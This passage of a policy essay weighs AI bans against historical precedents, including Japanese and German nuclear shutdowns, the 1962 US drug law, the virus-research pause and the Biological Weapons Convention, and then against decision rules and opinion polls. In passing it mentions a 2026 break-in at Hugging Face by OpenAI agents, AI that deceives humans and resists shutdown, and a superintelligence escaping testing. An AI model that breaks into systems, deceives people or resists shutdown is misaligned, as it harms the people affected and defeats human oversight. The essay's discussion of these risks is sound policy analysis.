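*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi 2019), an earlier draft, drew the bolder conclusion that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. World Nuclear News, a trade publication, headlined its story *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*. But the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation together, so the claim depends on the national extrapolation. The headline also goes further than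 the study, which compared the shutdown's deaths with those from the Fukushima accident, whereas closing reactors could only prevent a future accident.

The shutdown's harm should be weighed against the accidents it prevented. If each accident had killed as many people as Fukushima, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three in four years to save 4,500 lives. Japan's record gives no reason to expect that many. On these figures, the shutdown probably caused more deaths than it prevented, unless the accident people feared was much deadlier than Fukushima.

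The estimate of 4,500 deaths may be too high, though. Okinawa had no nuclear power, yet its electricity price rose by 14 percent between January 2011 and December 2014, compared with 38 percent in Tokyo. Fuel prices would therefore have raised bills somewhat even if the reactors had kept running, so some of the deaths are due to oil prices rather than the shutdown.

*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates a much larger number of deaths from a different cause, the government's campaigns to save electricity. To avoid blackouts, the government set regional targets for saving electricity, as high as 15 percent around Tokyo in 2011, and urged people to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C or use fans. By comparing regions with higher and lower targets, the paper estimates that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, many of them on very hot days. This is compatible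 with Neidell and colleagues' finding of no clear effect of prices on deaths from heat, because He and Tanaka think prices explain only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and that persuasion and social pressure did more. Much of the harm therefore came from how the government managed the shortage, and officials could have exempted frail old people from the advice without restarting any reactors.

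Germany closed eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in April 2023. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a computer model on hourly records from German power plants to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors closed in 2011 had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 draft had estimated about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year.

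*Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) concludes that officials would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the nuclear phase-out worthwhile. If a major accident cost €500 billion, a hypothetical figure, the closures would pay for themselves only if they prevented one every 60 to 170 years. Among the several hundred reactors worldwide, only two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have reached the top of the international scale for nuclear accidents. The paper concedes, however, that the benefits of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste are hard to measure.

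Other researchers dispute the baseline. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out*, compared Germany with a "synthetic" Germany, a weighted average of other European countries whose emissions had followed a similar path before the phase-out. Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were higher than the synthetic country's for years, but the gap began to narrow in 2017 and had closed by 2023, as Germany built more wind and solar power. *German energy transition (Energiewende) and what politicians can learn* goes further and argues that the phase-out itself sped up the growth of renewable energy, so it did not raise emissions when counted worldwide.

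The answer therefore depends on what Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. If it would have built the same wind farms anyway, it could have closed coal plants instead of reactors, and the phase-out kept doing harm even after Germany's emissions matched those of other countries. If the phase-out caused the building boom, the long-run harm is much smaller. In both cases, the harm includes deaths from the extra coal smoke before the emissions gap closed in 2023.

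Estimates of the German death toll also vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* gives 5,800 deaths, while WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from a campaign group that favours nuclear power, gives 24,000. The two estimates cover different periods, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

A training ban would resemble the nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany in that it would apply to a few producers who are easy to monitor. Those shutdowns suggest that a ban can cause deaths even if everyone obeys it, when people turn to a more harmful substitute. For AI, that substitute could be a less careful foreign developer. The comparison fails if the ban leaves existing systems running, because Japan and Germany took away electricity that people already depended on. A law that switched off models already working in hospitals would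 be much closer to the Japanese case than a law against training new models.

### Drug approval after 1962

The nuclear studies could measure what people lost when reactors closed, because those reactors had already been running. Losses from things that were never invented are harder to measure, but the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure them for American medicines.

Before 1962 a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration objected on safety grounds within 180 days. A 1962 law removed the deadline and required the company to prove that the drug worked. In effect, it banned every new drug until the agency approved it.

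Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, built a simple model of drug development from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new chemical compounds from how many prescriptions people bought, how much they spent on doctors, and how many compounds were already on sale. Projected past 1962, the model gave about 41 new compounds a year, but the actual number was 16.

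Having fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if salesmen had been fooling doctors, demand for a new drug should drop once doctors had used it for a few years. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman found little difference between demand at the start and four years later, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. He estimated the yearly gain from avoiding ineffective drugs at about $100 million, the loss from having fewer drugs and less information about them at $300 million to $400 million, and the loss from weaker competition at another $50 million. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all drug purchases.

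This test assumes that doctors find out which drugs work. Seidman's own account of the drug market gives a reason to doubt that, because a doctor who sees a few dozen patients without a controlled trial learns little about whether the drug or time cured them. If so, demand could have stayed steady because doctors kept believing in drugs that didn't work.

Critics also questioned whether the law caused the whole decline. The number of new compounds had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, although Peltzman's model accounts for nearly all of that fall. Britain, which did not adopt the American rules, provides a comparison. In 1960 and 1961 the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain, but from 1966 to 1971 it introduced only about half as many. This supports Peltzman's view that the law reduced the number of new compounds. Later economists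 who used Britain as a control found that research had become less productive there too, though the drop was smaller. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

The burden on companies grew. Seidman notes that the drug maker Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages about one product in 1938 and more than 72,000 pages about an anaesthetic in 1968. According to the Cato Institute, developing a drug took a couple of years before the law and most of a decade by the mid-1970s. Delay does the most harm when many people are dying of something the new product would prevent. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the faster approval of covid vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

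The largest gap in Peltzman's paper is safety, which he left for a separate study. Congress had acted because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it in early pregnancy. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market, but the manufacturer had sent 2.5 million tablets to doctors as an "experiment". Ten deformed babies were born in the United States to women who took these tablets. Thousands were born elsewhere. An official had blocked the drug under the old law, so the 1962 law can't be credited with preventing an American tragedy on that scale. The new law's benefit is in preventing later disasters like thalidomide, and Seidman points out that nobody knows how many there would have been with or without it.

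Drug licensing is the closest of these cases to a licensing system for AI, which could also suppress products without refusing any. But the harms differ in size and spread. A drug hurts the patients who take it, and a company can test it on a few hundred volunteers first and withdraw it if things go wrong. Nobody can withdraw published weights, and testing a superintelligence on a small group of volunteers would not limit the harm if the danger is that it escapes.

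### The pause on risky virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading through the air between mammals. Three years earlier, scientists in the Netherlands and Wisconsin had altered a deadly bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets. Accidents with anthrax and flu at government laboratories in 2014 made people doubt that labs could contain such viruses.

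The pause first halted 21 projects, but officials soon exempted about ten of them, which suggests that the original wording covered more than they wanted to stop. The government had announced the pause as temporary and used the time to commission a study of risks and benefits. In December 2017, once new rules were ready, it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. This is some evidence against the fear that every pause becomes permanent, though nobody was making billions from the research or lobbying to keep rivals out.

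No economist has produced an estimate like Peltzman's for this case. Supporters of the research said it would help spot dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines, but three years of lost work on a handful of projects is too little to show up in any health statistics. The dispute was about how dangerous the research was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing such work had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiment, replied that, by his calculation, this would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

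The outcome of the pause cannot show whether it reduced the risk of a laboratory pandemic. If the halted projects had together carried a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and the pause cut it in half, the chance of three years without a laboratory pandemic would have been 99.7 percent without the pause and 99.85 percent with it. Both sides would therefore have expected no pandemic, and it would take thousands of years of records to tell the two levels of risk apart.

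Bans meant to prevent rare disasters are generally hard to judge because the people they save can't be counted, while the people they harm sometimes can, as in the Japanese mortality records. Published studies therefore tend to give precise figures for a ban's harms and none for its benefits. A reader who treats the missing figure as zero will conclude that almost every precaution was a mistake. But the missing figure isn't evidence of a large benefit either. If it were, a government could defend any useless ban by pointing to disasters that didn't happen.

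Researchers can partly get around the problem by studying near misses and smaller accidents, which are more common. The frequency of laboratory infections, for example, helps them estimate how often a worse virus might escape. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is useful evidence for the same reason, but it doesn't show how often a small failure turns into a catastrophe.

The virus pause resembles an AI training pause in its purpose and in the kind of harm people feared. It was much easier to impose because the government funded the work and could stop paying, but it did not bind private or foreign laboratories. AI companies, by contrast, raise their own money, and a great many people want what they sell.

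### The Biological Weapons Convention

The treaty against biological weapons, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, is the only worldwide ban among the five cases. It forbids countries to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors to check compliance.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the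 truth in 1992.

The effect of the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to judge because nobody knows what governments would have done without it. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so that cannot count as an effect. Most countries seem never to have built a large programme. The treaty's defenders credit a strong taboo that it helped to establish, while sceptics reply that generals had little use for a weapon that is slow, unpredictable and liable to infect their own troops, and the facts fit both explanations. The main practical dispute has been over inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for them, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest drug companies.

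By contrast, the treaty prevented almost no beneficial work. It forbids work based on its purpose and leaves medical research legal, so scientists could keep studying anthrax to cure it. But the same wording made cheating easy to hide, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for bombs.

An AI treaty would face the same problem with data centres, though these are larger and use far more electricity than a germ laboratory, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would have inspectors. Demand is the greater difficulty, because both leading AI powers want advanced AI for their economies as well as their armies. Governments lost little by giving up biological weapons, and the one that most wanted them cheated on a huge scale.

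### When a ban does more harm than it prevents

The five cases are better evidence of how bans go wrong than of how often they do, because they are too few to support a statistical rule and are not a fair sample. People remember Prohibition because it went badly. A ban that stopped a dangerous technology before anyone had built it would leave no notorious failure to remember, and economists probably wouldn't study it.

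The best-documented harm from earlier bans came from substitutes. Japan and Germany closed their reactors without difficulty, but people died because the replacement power was expensive or polluting. For an AI ban, what companies' customers and rivals do next matters more than whether the companies obey. A ban is most likely to do net harm when it removes something people already rely on, or when the work passes to someone more dangerous.

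Prohibition also went wrong because its benefits shrank while its harms continued. The same is likely to happen with any ban on something that has many small suppliers and steady demand. This is a reason against trying to ban open models that people have already downloaded, and it would become a reason against a training ban if better methods let small groups train dangerous models.

Broader bans also did more harm. The 1962 drug law held back good medicines along with useless ones because officials had to treat every new drug as suspect until its maker proved otherwise. The weapons treaty and the virus pause did much less harm because the treaty covered only a narrow purpose, the pause covered only a few experiments, and ordinary people wanted nothing that either one forbade. So a ban on publishing models that can help make a pandemic virus should do little harm, while a ban on every model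 above a compute threshold should do a lot. But the evidence that either of the two narrow measures prevented a disaster is very weak.

None of the five can show that a ban on superintelligence would do more harm than good, because the feared harm, human extinction, is so much larger. Neidell and colleagues' national estimate for Japan is about 9 deaths per million people each year. If a worldwide AI ban killed people at the same rate, some 70,000 would die annually. The ban would still save lives on balance if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 110,000. A ban that delayed major cures could cause far more than 70,000 deaths a year, and would have to reduce the risk by correspondingly more.

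## How to choose when the risks are unknown and people disagree

Weighing the deaths a ban causes against the risk of extinction requires a probability of extinction, and AI researchers' estimates range from 0 to 100 percent. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, but the rules can lead to different decisions even when the choice is very simple. Suppose a government must either permanently ban a powerful new AI system or allow it, and the system, if allowed, will either kill everyone or make life better.

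### Expected value

Someone who follows the expected-value rule multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. Even without an agreed probability, the rule can show how high the risk would have to be for a ban to be the better choice. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates this limit with standard economic models. In the simplest one, people should keep using a risky AI as long as

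yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth from AI

Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American, who spends about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of spending. If AI makes people 10 percent richer each year and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the risk multiplied by 6 is 6 percent, which is less than the gain, so people should go ahead. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, the result is 12 percent and they should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, but experts disagree about the risk by far more than one percentage point.

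As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so they should stop at some point, which depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people facing the 1 percent risk should carry on for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but they would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. Suppose instead that well-being has a ceiling, and each doubling of income halves the remaining distance to it. People should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

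Jones's second model is closer to the choice between banning AI and allowing it, because people take the whole risk at once. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, incomes grow by 10 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which allowing AI is better than banning it.

| Effect of doubling a person's income | AI only makes people richer | AI also halves the death rate |
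|---|---|---|
| Adds nearly the same well-being each time | 35% | 57% |
| Halves the remaining distance to a ceiling | 4.9% | 29% |
| Removes three-quarters of that distance | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, an average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that money can provide, so even infinite wealth would raise the limit on acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent. But by the same formula, halving the death rate would justify a 26 percent risk even if AI added nothing to growth. So for anyone who thinks well-being has a ceiling, the case for allowing the AI depends almost entirely on medical progress.

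The assumptions in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) range from slightly more favourable to wealth than the top row to those of the middle row. According to the paper, this range covers the reasonable estimates from earlier research. The paper also points out that the few people who decide whether to deploy powerful AI may be unusually willing to take risks. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5 percent, is almost exactly at the middle row's limit if AI brings only wealth, and far below that row's limit if AI halves the death rate.

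Caring more about the distant future does not always favour a ban. In a version where AI brings unlimited wealth, Jones gave future generations more weight. This lowered the limit in the middle row from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, but raised it from 30 to 91 percent if it does, because all those generations would live longer too. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Anyone who thinks it is worse should accept less risk than these figures suggest.

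### Precaution

The *precautionary principle* does not require agreed probabilities. In a well-known weak version, the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this means a company can't defend itself merely by saying nobody has proved the danger. But it doesn't settle the choice between a ban and something milder, because a government still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

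Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, uses the principle in a similarly mild way. Horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. Klotz infers that the long-term value of general intelligence is uncertain and that people who build it artificially have a duty to be cautious, but does not ask anyone to abandon AI research. A company could claim to have met this duty by running one more safety test.

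Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, an activity that might cause serious harm must stop until its supporters prove it safe. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, came close to this position in September 2026 when, according to Common Dreams, he called for a pause because "even a 5% chance" of an AI-assisted bioweapon, entrenched dictatorship or economic collapse was too great.

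The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because regulation carries risks too. There may well be a 5 percent chance that a pause delays a treatment millions of people need, or gives the lead to a more reckless developer. If the principle rules out any option with a 5 percent chance of disaster, the government may neither pause AI nor allow it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

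A supporter can reply that preventing extinction should take priority because extinction is worse than anything a ban might do. That would remove the contradiction, but it would replace the principle with a different rule, one that compares worst cases.

### Maximin

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and life under a ban in the middle row of Jones's table is worth 100, allowing an AI that turns out to be safe is worth 141 if it halves the death rate and 105 if it only makes people richer. The worst outcome is 100 under a ban and 0 if the government allows the AI, so maximin favours the ban.

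Maximin would favour the ban just as firmly if the risk were one in a billion. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection with the example of a New Yorker who has a dull job and is offered a much better one in Chicago. Taking the new job would require a flight, and the plane might crash, so maximin requires the New Yorker to keep the dull job.

John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only when the probabilities are very unreliable, the chooser cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options have outcomes that are hard to accept. The New Yorker's choice does not meet the first two conditions, because airlines' accident rates are well known and the new job matters a great deal.

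The probabilities of an AI catastrophe are unreliable enough to meet the first condition, and extinction plainly meets the third. Whether the second is met again depends on what AI would do for medicine. If AI would only raise the score from 100 to 105, giving up that gain to be safe is sensible. It is much less sensible for someone with a fatal disease, who may die under either policy and whom only AI might save.

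For maximin to favor a ban, the ban must also guarantee its minimum outcome. If a secret project could kill everyone despite the ban, the worst outcome is 0 under both policies, and maximin ranks them equally. So maximin supports a well-enforced treaty more strongly than it supports a national ban.

Under a related rule, *minimax regret*, the government picks the option whose worst possible mistake is smallest. Banning a safe AI would lose 41 units and allowing a fatal one would lose 100, so the rule favours a ban. But with Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, a person would lose 1,360 years to a needless ban and only the 40 they would otherwise have had to a fatal launch, so the rule favours an immediate launch. In a choice this simple, minimax regret gives the same answer as assuming a 50 percent risk, which is far above most researchers' estimates.

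The rule may be more useful for choosing among milder policies. Gan applies it to a regulator who must divide an AI company's computing power among safety research, other research and customers without knowing how productive safety research will be. In Gan's tests, committing to a fixed division in advance has little downside, unless safety research also makes the models more capable.

### Option value

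A government can also wait and learn more before it decides. *Option value* is what it gains by keeping a choice open. Suppose the system has a 20 percent risk of killing everyone and would otherwise halve the death rate. If a safe launch is worth 141 and a permanent ban is worth 100, allowing the system now is worth 0.8 × 141, or about 113. If research during a pause would show whether the system is safe, the government could launch it if it is safe and keep it banned if it is fatal. That is worth 0.8 × 141 + 0.2 × 100, or about 133.

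The pause therefore gains 20 units over an immediate launch, minus the loss from waiting. In Jones's model, waiting loses a little under one unit a year, including the extra deaths before the AI arrives. On these figures, even a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it were certain to produce the answer, but it would be a pure loss if nobody learned anything from it.

The gain is also smaller if the ban might become permanent. If the research were certain to succeed, the chance of the ban becoming permanent would have to reach about 60 percent to cancel the benefit, ignoring what is lost by waiting. If the research had only a one-in-four chance of success, a 28 percent chance would be enough. People who want a pause on these grounds should therefore say what they expect to learn from it and how it will end.

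Option value is a stronger argument for delaying an open release than for delaying training, because nobody can undo an open release, and delaying training postpones some of the research that would show whether the model is safe.

### Consent to a shared risk

None of these rules takes account of whether people have agreed to the risk they face. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi stopped at a rising drawbridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent chance of killing the whole family in the back. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver does ask the family, though, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model that might kill everyone has asked hardly any of the eight billion people at risk.

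The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

Häggström asks for collective consent to superintelligence, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He does not think everyone must agree. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence, so giving each person a veto would amount to a prohibition. If earlier generations had applied the same rule to other large projects, most technological progress would have stopped. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström called for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population,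 which would be more than four billion people. No existing institution could ask that many people for their consent.

A ban can also harm people who have not agreed to it. A woman with a year to live may want AI companies to work as fast as they can, because she sees a treatment that AI might help find as her only chance. If nobody may risk her neighbours' lives without their consent, she can ask why her healthy neighbours may vote for a ban that takes away that chance without hers.

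Whether or not AI is banned, the decision is imposed on people who disagree with it, and people on both sides may die as a result. Many people think a dying patient should be free to try an experimental drug because she is risking only her own life. But if the drug had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, her consent would not be enough, however ill she was. The other patients would be asking only that she not endanger them. For the same reason, imposing the risk of AI seems harder to justify than imposing a ban.

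This difference matters less if the ban is dangerous too. People who support a ban that would probably give a careless foreign developer the lead are also risking other people's lives. The difference disappears if the banned system threatens nobody, as when a compute threshold stops a model that can only design drugs, because the ban then takes away the patient's chance without making anyone safer.

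Even when a ban is justified, a patient whose treatment it might delay bears an unusually large share of its harm for everyone else's benefit. That gives her a fair claim to something in return, such as more public money for research on her disease with the AI tools that remain legal.

### What polls have asked

Opinion polls are the closest thing so far to the vote Häggström wants. The table uses AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a Future of Life Institute survey, a Data for Progress poll about Sanders and Casar's bill, a YouGov poll in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), and an AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

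| Date and people asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, 2,344 UK adults | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support |
| September–October 2025, 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation of AI systems | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
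| June 2026, the same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% ban, 66% safety measures |
| September 2026, over 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| October 2026, US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In the June 2026 poll, support for the same ban fell by two-thirds when the alternative to it changed. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that the 63 percent who supported the ban were mostly rejecting an absence of rules. This seems right, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

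But the wording also favoured the milder option. It described safety measures that would prevent AI from "evading human control", which supporters of a ban doubt anyone knows how to build. The description of the ban, however, did not mention any delay to medicine. In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Taken literally, that is a pause on superintelligence, so many people apparently support a conditional ban when it is not called a ban.

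The September 2026 question combined a pause and a permanent ban, so it can't show how many people want only one of them. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of adults think superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it is proven safe. Of all adults, 30 percent chose never, so most of that majority would accept superhuman AI under some conditions. The institute and ControlAI both campaign for a ban, which may have influenced what they chose to ask.

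The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that 58 percent of survey respondents considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66 percent considered possible extinction a good reason not to. Extinction was a good reason for 79 percent of people who did well on a test of what AI can already do, compared with 48 percent of those who did badly. Informed voters might therefore be more cautious, but people who already followed the debate about risk would also have done better on the test, because it gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and resist being shut down.

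Majority opinion in the United States and Britain does not represent opinion worldwide. According to GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, people in China and India, about a third of humanity, are often more positive about AI than Americans and Britons. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which people wanted rules rather than bans. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, more than 40 percent were neutral or undecided about AI's merits.

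A lasting majority for a pause would give a legislature democratic grounds to act. It could also legitimately settle questions of value, such as how much economic growth a country should give up for safety. But whether safety measures would work as well as a ban is a question of fact, which a vote could not settle. The majority also could not make a 20-year prison sentence fit the offence or cancel the dying patient's claim. A majority for going ahead would have similar limits, because voters who accept a 5 percent risk of extinction also impose it on those who voted against it.

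### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. Feinberg's presumption in favour of liberty puts the burden on those who want a ban. Häggström puts it on developers, who he thinks should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. If the standard is proof, whichever side bears the burden loses, because nobody can prove in advance that a superintelligence would be safe or that it would be fatal.

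A fairer standard would depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In the middle row of Jones's table, where AI halves the death rate, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about two-thirds of a percentage point. A permanent ban is worthwhile only if the risk is above 29 percent and no later research will reduce it. If AI would bring only wealth, the thresholds fall to about 0.2 percentage points for the pause and 4.9 percent for the permanent ban. On either assumption, a legislature needs much less evidence for a short pause than for a permanent ban.

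To impose a short pause, then, the government should have to show that the danger is credible and that the delay will probably make the system safer or reveal more about it. Developers who want to go ahead should have to answer that evidence, because they would be risking other people's lives. The government should have to make its case again for each extension, ideally under a law that lapses unless the legislature renews it.

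Someone who wants a permanent ban has to show that waiting and research will not make the technology safe enough. Today's failures of control are good evidence about current methods but weak evidence about methods researchers may find in 30 years. The burden of proof is lighter for a national law than for a treaty, because a later legislature could repeal the law.

A ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe works like a pause at first, but it leaves the burden of proving safety on developers indefinitely. Scientists might never agree without experiments on advanced systems, so a government that imposes such a ban should say what evidence would end it and allow supervised research that could produce that evidence. Otherwise the ban is permanent in practice, and its supporters should have to justify it as permanent.
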